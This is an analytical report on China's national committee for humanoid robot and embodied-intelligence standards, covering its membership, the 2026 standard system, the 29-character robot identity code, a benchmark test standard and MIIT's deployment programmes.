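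Other evidence concerns state control more than the army. Zhu Hao works at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, which promotes Chinese encryption standards for industry. Li Wei is from a centre that helps protect critical information systems. Cheung infers that Chinese humanoids will have to use domestic encryption, which would make them harder to connect to foreign systems and could give the authorities access to the robots.

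Finally, Cheung lists members from companies under US restrictions. SenseTime is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits exports to the companies named, and on a Treasury list of companies in China's military-industrial complex. The US Department of Defense regards China Mobile as a Chinese military company. Cheung also describes Huawei and ZTE as long-standing Entity List companies, but the Commerce Department removed ZTE from that list in 2017. ZTE has faced other US restrictions since then.

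These affiliations are mostly accurate, and they show that organisations with military customers can read drafts early, object to them and vote. They do not show what those organisations have asked for. If MIIT had cared only about civilian robots, it would very likely have invited the same universities, which are among China's strongest in engineering. The ministry itself administers the ones that belong to the Seven Sons. It would also have wanted Huawei for communications and SenseTime for computer vision. Fan Chang's membership is harder to explain this way, though the 43rd Institute specialises in miniature electronic circuits, which have obvious uses in a robot. Since the list would look much the same either way, it is weak evidence of whether MIIT also had military uses in mind.

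Some of the details are also weaker than Cheung suggests:

- Cheung finds the committee's size unusual at 65 members. MIIT's committee on pilot production has 80, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has decided to establish* (2025).
- Cheung places Han Zhenfeng's institute under the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. It belongs to the Ministry of Emergency Management, which is a civilian ministry, although that ministry did take over firefighting units from the armed police in 2018.
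- Zhu Hao heads the standardisation institute at the academy, which is reason enough to invite Zhu to a standards committee. A seat for an encryption specialist doesn't make encryption compulsory, and the committee's sector standards are voluntary in any case.
- The United States did not restrict every company for military reasons. By Cheung's own account, it acted against SenseTime over facial recognition and mass surveillance.

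Future standards may not all be voluntary. In August 2026 Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning at the secretariat, told Yang that research had begun on several mandatory national standards. Yin presented them as safety measures covering product safety, the ethics of algorithms and data privacy. If SAMR and SAC approve such standards, the people who shaped them will have influenced binding rules.

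Cheung could have found better support in MIIT's 2024 proposal, which includes security patrols, disaster rescue and dangerous work in the committee's scope. These are state functions, and a robot that can carry a load through a collapsed building could carry one on a battlefield. It is therefore hard to dispute a milder version of the argument, that common joints, connectors and data formats make robots cheaper and easier to repair for armies as well as other buyers, whether or not anyone on the committee intended this.

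MERICS gives a more cautious account of the industry. It agrees that China's military and security aims help robot companies win state support, but finds that many of the companies try to stay away from non-civilian uses. It expects defence or police ties to become harder for them to avoid. On this reading, the pressure comes from national strategy and state money, and would exist without a standards committee. MERICS mentions the committee only briefly, as one of several industrial policy measures.

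Neither MIIT nor CIE seems to have answered Cheung publicly. Their stated reasons for founding the committee are commercial. The texts of the standards will be better evidence of the committee's purpose than its list of members. For example, a requirement to withstand deliberate radio jamming would be hard to justify for a household robot.

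## 28 February 2026: the HEIS meeting and the standard system

The humanoid committee held its first annual meeting on Saturday 28 February 2026, 64 days after MIIT founded it. The members met in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, and released the Standard System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence (2026 Edition). A photo caption in *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) dates the meeting to Friday, and the article's Hong Kong version gives 27 February, but state television reported it on the 28th as that day's news.

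The system sorts the standards the industry needs into six parts. It came with two "initiatives", which are appeals to companies to cooperate, and a list of 52 standards to write first.

### The speakers and the state of the industry

The committee hosted the meeting for officials, companies, researchers and investors, according to CCTV's *China's First National-Level Standard System* (我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布, 2026). The programme included a round table on speeding up the industry's development, Yang and Guo reported.

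Most of the speakers quoted in the press were committee members. Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AGIBOT, both deputy chairs, argued for common standards, and Wang Xingxing showed a video of robots assembling parts in a factory. Members from the robot makers Robotera and Galaxea, the touch-sensor company PaXini and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also spoke. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, was quoted but is not a member, though SESEC's member list includes Li Hailei from the same company.

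Several speakers talked about consistency, meaning whether all the robots in a batch behave alike. Chen Jianyu, Robotera's founder, described a batch in which a few robots walked badly. It took a long search to find the cause, which was a worker's poor gluing during motor assembly, according to Global Times' *China's First "Humanoid Robot Standard System"* (中国首个"人形机器人标准体系"出炉, 2026). Chen added that other faults appear only after long use and take the makers completely by surprise.

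According to the World Internet Conference, Gao Jiyang of Galaxea said that AI can make small mechanical differences worse. A model trained to pick up a cup with one robot may miss it with another whose arm is a few millimetres off. Makers therefore have to calibrate each robot's sensors, structure and software together.

Zhao said that each car part has dozens or even hundreds of established suppliers, while humanoid makers have few to choose from. Zhao also said that a robot stays competitive for one or two years at most, which is too short for its maker or suppliers to build up volume.

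Nearly every report of the meeting repeated MIIT's figures of more than 140 humanoid makers and more than 330 models. Shipments in 2025 came to about 17,000, according to Economic Information Daily's *Embodied Intelligence Standards Continue to Improve* (具身智能标准持续完善, 2026). That is roughly 50 robots per model. A few popular models probably account for most sales, so many others must have tiny production runs. A supplier can't make joints cheaply for a customer that builds a few dozen robots, but it might if ten such customers agreed on the same joint.

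These figures show that the industry is fragmented, but not that a lack of standards caused it. New industries often start with many incompatible designs while companies find out which ones work, and a standard written too early can lock in a poor design.

Views also differed on how mature the industry was. Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics poised to spur industry* (2026) called 2025 the first year of mass production. Xiong Youjun, the deputy chair from the Beijing innovation centre, thought 2026 might be the first, and said that many humanoids were still samples just out of the laboratory. Zhao considered the industry far from mass production.

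### The 52 priority standards and the two initiatives

CCTV mentions a "list of key standard projects" but doesn't say how many there are. The figure of 52 comes from SESEC, which calls the list initial. In its article on the committee, SESEC describes these standards as urgent and says they cover areas such as safety protocols, data benchmarks and multimodal perception (combining senses such as sight and touch). Huanqiu had already listed all three areas among the urgent subjects when MIIT founded the committee, so the priorities seem to have changed little in two months.

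SESEC does not give the 52 titles. Its table of "key standards" is a different list, selected by the AI subcommittee (SAC/TC 28/SC 42). Of the table's 14 entries, ten are national projects, three are sector standards under CESI, and only one, on managing a humanoid throughout its life, belongs to the humanoid committee. Nine of the national projects are non-binding guidance documents, as the letter Z in their project numbers shows, although SESEC labels the national projects "GB", the prefix for mandatory standards.

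MIIT still has to approve each project on the committee's list. Jiang Lei, the deputy chair from the Shanghai centre, told Xinhua that the committee aims to complete each standard within six months, and that the results "must be usable standards".

A standard can feasibly be finished in six months on the sector route. Many national standards take 18 months, and if Zhao is right about how quickly robots go out of date, they could describe machines that are no longer sold. Liang Jing, the secretary-general, told Global Times that the system includes a fast track for urgent standards and a way to update the plan regularly.

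The short timetable is a drawback, especially for safety. Drafters need test results to back their figures, and some of the faults Chen described take a long time to appear. Six months may be enough to agree on the shape of a connector, but it is too short to learn how often a knee joint fails after three years of warehouse work.

SESEC translates the titles of the two initiatives as the Cooperation Initiative on Humanoid Robot Identity Management Mechanism and the Industry Safety Development Initiative for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence. Identity management means giving each robot a traceable number, an idea the committee turned into a standard that spring. CCTV describes the initiatives as work on basic rules and the security of the industry but reports no specific commitments.

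An initiative (倡议) creates no legal duty, but it lets the committee ask companies to start cooperating before anyone has drafted a standard, consulted on it and sent it to the ministry.

### The six parts and their working groups

CCTV gives a short official description of each part, and *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (Tang, 2026) has an English version. The committee has one working group for each part, numbered WG1 to WG6. Most of the examples below are real projects, but their place in the system is inferred from the descriptions.

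Common foundations are general standards that guide work in the other five parts. One example would be a method for grading what a humanoid can do. Xinhua reported that MIIT included this subject in its draft national guideline of August 2026. SESEC lists the AI subcommittee's project on grading embodied intelligence as cancelled.

WG1, the general group, handles this part. It also plans the whole standard system, according to Tianyi Digital Life (2026). Tianyi, a China Telecom subsidiary, announced in August that it had joined four of the groups. China Telecom has no seat on the committee itself.

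WG3 handles the part of the system on brain-like and intelligent computing. Chinese engineers divide a robot's control software into a "cerebrum", which interprets an instruction and plans the task, and a "cerebellum", which turns the plan into balanced movement. This part covers both, along with data handling from start to finish and the training, running and deployment of AI models. Xinhua's translation, "neuromorphic computing", is misleading because that term normally refers to chips that imitate nerve cells, and the official description mentions no such chips.

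One example is the specification for collecting embodied-intelligence data, a sector standard under CESI that was awaiting approval when SESEC compiled its table. Such a standard could settle how to label a recording and how to match each camera image with the position of the robot's joints at that moment. Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said at the meeting that companies use different formats and labels, so developers repeat one another's work. WG3 is also the only group whose leaders SESEC mentions. It says experts from CESI are co-chairs but doesn't name them.

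WG2 is responsible for limbs and components, including the torso, arms, legs, feet and dexterous hands, and modules for movement, sensing and communication. According to Xinhua, MIIT invited comments in June 2026 on a proposed sector standard, *Humanoid Robots: General Technical Requirements for Interconnect Systems* (人形机器人 互连系统通用技术要求). The standard probably falls under WG2, and its title suggests that it deals with the cables and connectors that join a robot's parts.

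WG4 covers complete machines and systems, which includes the whole robot, its system software and the way hardware and software work together. Chen's story about the glue suggests a hypothetical standard that would set how many robots from each batch a maker should test and how much their walking may differ. The fault showed up when the assembled robots walked, and testing each motor separately might not have revealed it.

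The applications part, under WG5, covers the development, operation and maintenance of robots for particular uses. One proposed sector standard concerns electricity substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30 percent of the inspection points, Xinhua reported. The draft covers terms, eight groups of technical requirements and the management of the robots from start to finish. MIIT proposed another standard, for appliance factories, which includes measures of how well a humanoid does its job.

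The last part, safety and ethics, applies throughout a robot's life. Liang Jing told Global Times that it covers four subjects: the physical machine, networks and data, the robot's intelligent behaviour, and ethical governance. In an interview excerpted in China Daily, Liang Jing and Jiang Lei called for rules on when a robot may decide for itself and when a person should step in. Such a standard might require a care robot to stop and call a nurse if the patient resists being lifted. WG6 is in charge of this part, though its name includes only safety, not ethics.

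The parts overlap. A limit on how hard a robot hand may squeeze a patient's arm could come under limbs, applications or safety, so three groups could set three different limits. Someone has to decide which group writes it, and WG1 seems the obvious choice to make that decision, given its planning role.

### What changed from the 2024 draft

MIIT's proposal of 2024 had five parts, and most of them survived in some form.

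| Part in February 2026 | Working group | Closest part in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Common foundations | WG1 | Common foundations |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | WG3 | None; perhaps included in "key technologies" |
| Limbs and components | WG2 | Components and assemblies |
| Complete machines and systems | WG4 | Complete machines and key technologies |
| Applications | WG5 | Applications |
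| Safety and ethics | WG6 | Safety |

The separate part for the robot's "brain" is the biggest change. SESEC's account of the committee's mandate may show an intermediate step. It lists six fields that closely resemble the system's six parts, but with "key technologies" in place of brain-like computing. MIIT may first have separated key technologies from complete machines and then narrowed that category to data and AI.

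The change reflects what the industry saw as its problems. In the 2024 proposal, MIIT listed perception and decision-making as urgent but didn't mention training data. By February 2026, Wang Zhongyuan was complaining that good data and standards for it were scarce, and Jiang Lei called data scarcity a critical challenge. The new part also overlaps with the AI subcommittee's national projects on data quality and on large models for robots.

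The title of the safety part includes ethics. Liang Jing told Global Times that the drafters had considered the social problems that mass use of such products would bring, but gave no examples.

Safety also moved from second place in the draft to last in the system, although the order is a weak indication of priority. Liang Jing and Jiang Lei called safety standards the most pressing, and listed battery management and hardware reliability among the needs.

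The standard system still has no separate part for testing. That makes sense for testing a joint or a battery, but a buyer wants to compare whole robots doing the same job, which requires WG3, WG4 and WG5 to agree on what they measure.

### Who drafted the system

The committee developed the system with more than 120 research institutes, companies and industry users, according to SESEC. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) gives the same account, while Tang puts the number at exactly 120. These reports summarise the system but don't reproduce its full text or name the contributors, so they don't show which company influenced which part.

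Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes the 120 as "researchers, executives, and policymakers" at the meeting. This is probably a misreading, since Chinese state media and SESEC all link the number to the drafting.

If the figure is right, at least 48 organisations without a seat on the committee took part in the work, since the committee's 76 members come from only 72 employers. But taking part could mean anything from writing a chapter to answering a questionnaire.

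The timetable makes it unlikely that 120 organisations wrote the text together. The members discussed plans for the system at their first session on 26 December, and the committee released it about two months later, with the Spring Festival holiday in between. MIIT's five-part draft was already more than a year old. A small team probably revised that draft and collected comments from everyone else.

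CIE's staff are the most likely candidates for that team. Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning at the secretariat, told Yang that the secretariat had worked on "top-level design" since December, and that the results included the overall structure of the standard system and a list of projects. Yin works there and may have given colleagues too much credit. But secretariats normally draft and circulate plans, and this account fits the short timetable.

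CESI has a narrower documented role, supplying a deputy secretary-general and the co-chairs of WG3. By the time of SESEC's report, CESI had led or managed 12 national and sector projects in the field and released the first version of EIbench, a set of tests for embodied intelligence. SESEC does not say that CESI wrote the part on computing, though it would be a natural author.

Later events offer only weak evidence about the other groups. At the committee's July meeting, experts and companies discussed a "sub-system" of standards for each group's field, according to China Science Daily's *A Conference on Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence in Zhejiang* (聚焦人形机器人与具身智能，这场会议在浙江召开, 2026). By the summer, then, each group probably managed its own section of the plan, but that doesn't show that the groups wrote those sections in February.

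CESI also runs the secretariat of the AI subcommittee. SESEC speculates that the humanoid committee will complicate a rivalry that began when MIIT founded its own AI committee in 2024. CESI has promised to coordinate the two sides' work. As co-chairs of WG3, its experts can spot duplicate projects early, but they can also argue for leaving a subject to the subcommittee.

### The reasons insiders gave

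Wang Xingxing's case for standards was about factory work. Unitree wants humanoids to carry out long chains of tasks, such as picking up a part, checking it, fitting it and passing the product on. Small failure rates compound over such a chain. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step job only about 60 percent of the time, assuming the steps are independent.

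A standard can make claims about reliability comparable, though it can't make the robot more reliable. Without an agreed definition of the job, one company might count a dropped part as a failure while another lets the robot pick it up and try again. This is presumably why Wang Xingxing listed common task definitions and evaluation systems among the immediate priorities, along with safety standards.

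Peng Zhihui had studied many industrial jobs. Of those that people do well and traditional automation does badly, close to 80 percent depended heavily on touch. Peng blamed this bottleneck on the lack of a standard technical approach to touch sensors.

The percentage applies only to factory jobs that automation already handles badly. Neither Global Times nor Xinhua reports how many jobs Peng studied or how Peng decided that touch was important, so the figure is best read as an experienced manufacturer's estimate. It is believable because pushing a flexible cable into a socket is easy for a person who can feel the resistance but hard for a machine that relies on vision alone.

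It is less clear that standards are what touch sensors need most. Some sensors measure changes in electrical resistance, some use magnets, and some have a small camera behind a soft skin. Nobody yet knows which will work best in a robot's fingertips. If the committee chose one approach now, it could discourage companies from improving the others. The committee could instead standardise the test and the format of the sensor's signal, and let makers choose how their sensors work. A robot company could then compare two very different sensors and swap one for the other.

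Liang Jing told Global Times that the system joins humanoids and embodied intelligence because humanoids are the typical "benchmark product" of embodied intelligence and the best body for it, and because the two fields depend on each other technically and commercially. This is the clearest official reason for the pairing, which also appears in the committee's title.

The technical connection is real, but the claim that humanoids are the best body is harder to support. In 2025 humanoids accounted for about 2.11 billion yuan, or 37 percent, of China's market of about 5.74 billion yuan for industrial robots with embodied intelligence, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in *China Electronics News*. Factory customers spent more on conventional industrial robots with added AI.

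The combined system is still based on humanoids. Its limbs and components part includes the torso, legs and feet, most of which a warehouse arm doesn't have. Makers of other robots may find the computing part useful but much of the rest irrelevant.

Liang also expected the system to cut costs by making parts interchangeable, give each use its own rules, reassure buyers about safety and help the industry agree on common approaches. Liang said it would also steer research money towards core problems and away from duplicated basic work. These benefits depend on companies using the standards, most of which were still to come in February.

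The speakers' employers stand to gain from the work. PaXini would benefit if its sensors became the reference for a touch standard. Unitree and AGIBOT would benefit if the official tests resembled jobs their robots already do well. The secretariat also has an interest in showing that the plan matters.

Self-interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, and standards don't always favour the biggest companies. Interchangeable joints and hands would also help a small newcomer, which could buy good parts without designing them. A large company that makes its own joints might prefer to keep them incompatible. Who benefits will depend on the details of each standard, such as whether a connector is a new design that everyone has to adopt or one that a leading company already sells.

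### What "national" means here

Xinhua called the plan China's "first national standard system" for the field, and many other reports described it similarly. The description is accurate about the plan's scope, because a committee of a central ministry issued it for the whole country and it covers the full supply chain and a robot's entire life cycle.

The English phrase can mean either a national system of standards or a system of national standards. The Chinese wording is clearer. CCTV's headline uses 国家级 ("national-level"), while the legal category of national standard is 国家标准. A national-level plan need not contain any national standards.

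CCTV's report says the committee's next step is to develop sector standards (行业标准) within the system. MIIT's 2024 proposal had likewise asked the committee for a "sector standard system". The first six national standards for humanoids take effect only on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *Experts Explain the First Six National Humanoid Robot Standards* (专家解读首批六项人形机器人国标, 2026).

Some English reports add to the confusion. SESEC calls the meeting's host a "National Technical Committee" of MIIT, although it describes the committee correctly elsewhere. Xinhua describes the plan as a step towards regulating the industry, and its longer report says that "clear regulatory lane markings" are now in place. Xinhua and Tang both write that application standards "govern" the development and operation of robots, as if the standards already existed.

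In March, Xinhua repeated Liang's claim that the system resolves the lack of rules for putting robots to work. In June, it reported that missing standards were still holding back the use of humanoids in substations, and that MIIT was asking for comments on whether to start writing a standard for this use.

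## March to June 2026: the first standards and the robot identity code

The first standard that the humanoid committee is known to have released is the *Specification for the Full Lifecycle Management of Humanoid Robots* (人形机器人 全生命周期管理规范), which gives each humanoid a permanent identity code and sets out duties for those who make, sell, repair and scrap it. In February the project was still at the preliminary-research stage, according to SESEC's table of key standards. On 22 May the committee presented the finished text in Beijing, along with an online platform for registering robots.

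A second standard, on testing embodied intelligence, took effect on 1 June, though it probably came from a different committee. That month, MIIT also proposed sector standards for particular workplaces and began a programme to put robots there.

### What kind of standard the specification is

Three months is very short for a sector standard. The specification appears to be a group standard, which doesn't need the ministry's approval. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) says only group standards had come out so far, while work on mandatory national standards and sector standards was under way. The article also refers to a "unified national standard", which can't be right in the legal sense.

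In August, Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that the committee wanted to turn lifecycle management into national and sector standards. This is consistent with the specification being a group standard, since the committee would not need to do this if it were already a national or sector standard.

None of the press reports gives the specification's number or names the body that issued it. The issuer was most likely CIE, which already publishes group standards, rather than the committee.

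CESI and CIE jointly organised the drafting, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Chen Zishuai (2026) reported in *28,000 Robots Have "ID Numbers"* (2.8万台机器人有"身份证号"了) that the committee also consulted more than 50 makers of complete robots, including Unitree, UBTech and the Beijing innovation centre. That is about a third of the industry, whereas 20 robot makers have seats on the committee.

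The national code has 29 characters, and its format may be older than its launch. *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 19 May that Hubei province was preparing to number some of its humanoids. According to Humanoid Guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*, the Hubei innovation centre, which has a member on the committee, had designed a code of the same length and was waiting for national standards before it began official numbering.

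As a group standard, the specification binds only the companies that agree to apply it, and it gives no authority the power to take an uncoded robot off the market. Much of the coverage suggests that it is mandatory. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". The Chinese slogan, 无编码、不出厂 ("no code, no leaving the factory"), is narrower because it concerns what makers release from their own factories. Economic Information Daily was closer to the legal position when it described the specification as reference guidance for makers, importers, sellers, users, recyclers and regulators.

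Companies can still choose to take on obligations. More than 30 leading humanoid makers signed agreements to join the scheme, as did Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Ningbo and other cities in a group called the 20 AI Cities. A maker that publicly declares it follows the specification also takes on civil liability.

### The 29 characters

The code has four fields. Many reports call the characters digits, but the first two are letters.

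| Field | Length | What it identifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | Where the robot comes from, using the two-letter codes in GB/T 2659.1 | CN |
| Company | 4 | The manufacturer | AB12 |
| Product model | 6 | The model, its technical features and when it left the factory | HX2605 |
| Serial number | 17 | The individual robot | 00000000000012345 |

The specification requires the code to be unique and to stay the same throughout the robot's life. TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026) reports that the platform assigns the code when the robot leaves the factory. Dong Jian, who directs CESI's information technology research centre, told Chen that the technology was easy but that compatibility and agreement were hard, because the leading makers already had numbering systems. The drafters therefore seem to have let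 companies define some of the code themselves. With 17 characters available, a maker can probably keep its existing serial numbers and put them in the last field.

Yu Xiuming, a vice-president of CESI, gave three reasons for a common code. Companies' codes were incompatible, so nobody could identify robots across the industry. Humanoids were entering public places and bringing hazards such as overheating batteries, moving limbs and loss of control. And when something went wrong, the companies involved could blame one another. Yu also expected the code to help exports by giving other countries a basis for recognising Chinese robots, but that depends on foreign regulators accepting the code.

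### One robot from sale to scrapping

Suppose a Chinese company sells a humanoid robot to a shopping centre in Chengdu. Xinhua and Chen report the duties below, but the robot and its problems are invented.

**Sale.** The maker needs a quality-control system covering the whole production process. The maker gives the robot its code before shipping and records the main parameters in a technical file with a common format. The specification requires an entry in the product information system for every humanoid sold or used in China. Neither report makes clear whether the maker, the seller or the shopping centre must file it.

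**Repair.** A year later, a motor in the robot's knee fails. The repair company should be qualified to maintain humanoids. If the motor counts as a key component, the company needs authorisation from the "managing party" (管理方) before replacing it. It must then relink the code to the repaired robot and retest it. These rules are sensible for a part that keeps a heavy robot upright. But if the managing party turns out to be the manufacturer, it could refuse to authorise independent repairers and charge what it likes.

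If the maker discovers that the same motor is failing in other robots, it must recall them immediately and update their records. A common register should make the affected robots much easier to find, especially after a resale.

**Accident.** The robot falls and injures a shopper. Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chair, used this kind of case to justify the scheme, arguing that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective.

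The code and the register would quickly show who made the robot, whether anyone had replaced the knee motor and tested it afterwards, and whether a recall was outstanding. To find out why the robot fell, an investigator would also need a log of the joint positions, the operator's commands and the software version at the time. Yu listed software updates among the reasons responsibility can be unclear, and a faulty update installed the night before could easily look like an operator's mistake.

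It is unclear how much of this data the scheme collects. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system logs joint wear, battery status and the robot's AI training history. The Chinese accounts describe codes, technical files and filings, but no continuous feed of data from working robots. If they are right, the scheme does not yet supply the real-time data that Xie's argument depends on. Either way, ordinary law still determines who pays the shopper.

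Before a scrapped robot is recycled, somebody must erase its stored data and remove every link to its identity code. The recycler then dismantles the robot and sends hazardous waste, such as the battery, to a qualified company. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot. The ban covers only scrapped robots, so owners can presumably still sell working ones second-hand.

Yu said in Ben Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* that the specification also applies to users, but the filing rule is the only reported one that might directly affect the shopping centre.

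Xinhua and Chen also mention only one privacy safeguard, the erasure of data at the end of the robot's life. Before then, a humanoid may spend years recording shoppers or a family at home. The committee's plans could add to that data. Guangming Daily reported that further standards would cover identity recognition, product certification and electronic geofencing, which uses software to keep a robot inside a permitted area. Geofencing requires tracking the robot's location. If the platform stored the locations of a robot that accompanied an elderly person, it would also hold a record of that person's movements.

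Xinhua and Chen quote officials, CESI's experts and a Unitree manager, but no critics, so the organisers did not have to say in these reports who can see the platform's records or how long it keeps them.

### The platform and the 28,000 robots

The committee launched the platform on 22 May in the Beijing development zone where it had held the HEIS meeting. Some June reports describe the launch as if it had just happened. The platform is meant to follow a robot from research and production through sale, use and repair to recycling. Beijing Daily describes it as a tool for more precise government regulation and a way for companies to cut costs.

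Guangming Daily reported that people who meet a robot in the street can scan its "ID card" with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. The report may have been premature, since Beijing Daily wrote a week later that dedicated ID cards were expected in the future.

By the day of the launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies, so makers must have registered many robots before the public had seen the standard. The total is well above the 17,000 or so humanoids that Chinese companies shipped in 2025, so it must include robots from other years or codes for machines not yet sold. Unitree must account for a good part of it, since Wang Qizhou, a deputy general manager there, told Xinhua that all of the company's robots were connected to the platform.

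The same figure has been repeated since. Xinhua's English report in June attributed it to companies that had signed up "since its launch", and in August Xu Xiaolan of CIE again said that more than 28,000 robots had identities. The August statement is therefore not evidence that registration grew over the summer. A new total would show whether makers kept registering robots after the launch publicity.

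### A draft rule with a different code

Registration under the committee's scheme is voluntary, but MIIT has since proposed a compulsory scheme. National Business Daily (2026) reported that one of the ministry's equipment industry departments published draft interim measures on robot identification codes on 5 November 2026. The comment period ran until 5 December, according to IT Home's *MIIT Consults on Interim Measures for Robot "ID Cards"* (工信部就机器人"身份证"暂行办法征求意见, 2026).

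The draft covers industrial, service and special-purpose robots as well as humanoids. CFi.CN's *MIIT Issues a Document on Robots* (工信部发文，事关机器人, 2026) describes the main duties for manufacturers:

- They must give every robot a code before it leaves the factory, in a form that people can read, a form that machines can read, and a digital form stored in the robot.
- They must file each code they use within 20 working days and keep evidence that the information is correct.
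- They can normally request codes for up to three times the previous year's output, so a company that built 1,000 robots last year could get 3,000 codes. A company that needs more has to document its production.
- They lose any codes that they requested in one year and have not filed by 31 January of the next.

The draft measures rely on GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard from the robot committee (SAC/TC 591). IT Home points out that the measures would make this voluntary standard binding in practice, but it also describes the standard as still open for comment. That is puzzling because SAMR and SAC normally assign a full number only when they approve a standard's final text.

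The new code doesn't match the committee's. Its four parts are a manufacturer code, a product description, a sequence number and "other codes", with no separate field for the country. Makers would file their own serial numbers for robots sold before the measures take effect. A humanoid registered in May could therefore have a 29-character code that the compulsory system doesn't use, unless MIIT combines the two.

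MIIT is also still considering a separate code for humanoids. Xinhua reported that its draft national guideline of August includes standards on how to define, construct and recognise a humanoid's unique identifier. Makers would have good reason to object if each machine had to have two codes.

### YD/T 6770-2026: a way to test embodied intelligence

YD/T 6770-2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Key Basic Technologies: Benchmark Test Method for Embodied Intelligence* (人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能基准测试方法), took effect on 1 June. It is a voluntary sector standard approved by MIIT. As a test method, it specifies how a laboratory should measure a robot's performance but does not necessarily set a pass mark.

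A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare different systems. According to Economic Information Daily, the standard covers how to set up the test environment, build the library of tasks, run the test and calculate the results. It applies to both simulations and real environments.

A hypothetical test of putting a cup on a shelf shows why each of these matters. Engineers can simulate the task thousands of times with different cups, lighting and starting positions. This costs little, but simulated cups don't slip exactly as real ones do, so the laboratory also needs trials with a physical robot. The task library has to define success, for example whether the cup must stand upright and whether the robot may try twice. The test procedure sets the number of trials and when a person may intervene. The metrics might then include the success rate and the average time.

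Testers can easily underestimate how many trials they need. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding eight or fewer times in ten trials, so a buyer who compared two robots on ten trials each could easily pick the worse one.

Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, expected the standard to steer research towards promising methods, help buyers choose products and stop poor robots from displacing better ones. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AGIBOT, thought it would make different technical approaches comparable and move attention to abilities that others can verify and reproduce. Zhu added that the standard would have to keep changing as companies tested robots in factories, homes and shops. One reason to change it is that companies can train their robots on the exact tasks in a public task library, and the scores then overstate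 how well the robots handle new tasks.

Economic Information Daily doesn't name the committee or the drafters. The humanoid committee probably didn't write the standard, because it was only five months old when the standard took effect. The standard's title begins with "Artificial Intelligence", its YD/T prefix belongs to the communications industry, and the expert who explained it works at CAICT, which suggests that CAICT led the drafting, probably through MIIT's AI committee. CESI has its own tests, EIbench, so two institutes tied to the same ministry offer ways to measure embodied intelligence.

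### The June proposals

On 22 June Xinhua reported that MIIT was inviting comments on a batch of proposed sector standards, several of them for humanoids. The list included technical requirements for use in substations and appliance factories, a specification for after-sales service and general requirements for interconnection. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) also lists one on automatic battery swapping. These were proposals to start work on standards that did not yet exist.

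Neither report names the people or organizations that proposed or drafted the standards. Some committee members have an obvious interest in particular standards, such as China Southern Power Grid in the one for substations and Haier and Hisense in the one for appliance factories.

The argument for the substation standard is that wheeled robots can't reach about 30 percent of inspection points. That doesn't show that a humanoid is the best way to reach them, since a four-legged robot, a drone or a fixed camera could cover some of them, perhaps more cheaply. The project may also conflict with SAMR's limit on sector standards that involve more than one ministry, because electricity isn't one of MIIT's industries.

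The case for the appliance standard is more practical, since several appliance makers already have humanoids in their factories and need a way to judge the results. MIIT hopes other industries can adapt its indicators. The standard would complement YD/T 6770-2026, because a robot that does well on general tasks may still be too slow at fitting a refrigerator door seal.

The after-sales standard could fill some of the gaps in the lifecycle specification, for instance by settling who may authorise a repair.

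### Putting robots to work by November

Also in June, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the large enterprises owned by the central government, started a "real-scene training" (实景实训) programme. Robots are trained and tested at working sites, and the programme has deployment targets for November 2026.

Provincial industry departments and central enterprises submit the plans, using an official *Work Plan Template* (人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）, 2026). Each plan lists a site and its user, the problem to solve, measurable technical requirements, the partners and the number of robots. The user must also say whether it aims to repeat the job within its own organisation, elsewhere in its industry or in other industries. The programme covers four-legged robots as well as humanoids.

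The template includes a worked example from a battery factory. In the final test of each battery pack, a worker plugs in a connector that carries several hundred volts and risks an electric arc. The factory makes many products in small batches, so conventional automation is difficult. The example sets these targets for a group of ten robots:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Recognising connectors, cables and plugs | At least 98% correct |
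| Position of the plug | Within 0.5 mm |
| Angle of the plug | Within 0.5° |
| Time for each operation | At most 15 seconds |
| Successful operations | At least 99% |

At a 99 percent success rate, a robot working without a break at 15 seconds per operation would perform 240 operations an hour and fail two or three times. Ten robots would fail about 24 times an hour, and if a worker had to deal with each failure, people would still be handling high-voltage plugs. The first and last targets are also hard to reconcile, because a robot that misidentifies 2 percent of the parts can reach 99 percent success only if some of those errors don't matter or the robot may try again. The example doesn't specify which of these applies, as a good test standard would have to.

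Shanghai's *Application Template* (人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版, 2026) for the same programme lists work from warehousing, catering and retail to medical care and disaster relief. Applicants need a real, highly standardised workplace with clear requirements and a sound economic case. They should change the site as little as possible and reuse existing equipment. This condition favours humanoids, whose main commercial advantage is that they can work in places built for people.

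The programme suits the June proposals well because China Southern Power Grid, as a central enterprise, could offer a substation, and appliance makers could apply through their provinces. Fan Bin, an official in MIIT's science and technology department, told Xinhua that the ministry also wanted to use robots' identity codes more at real sites.

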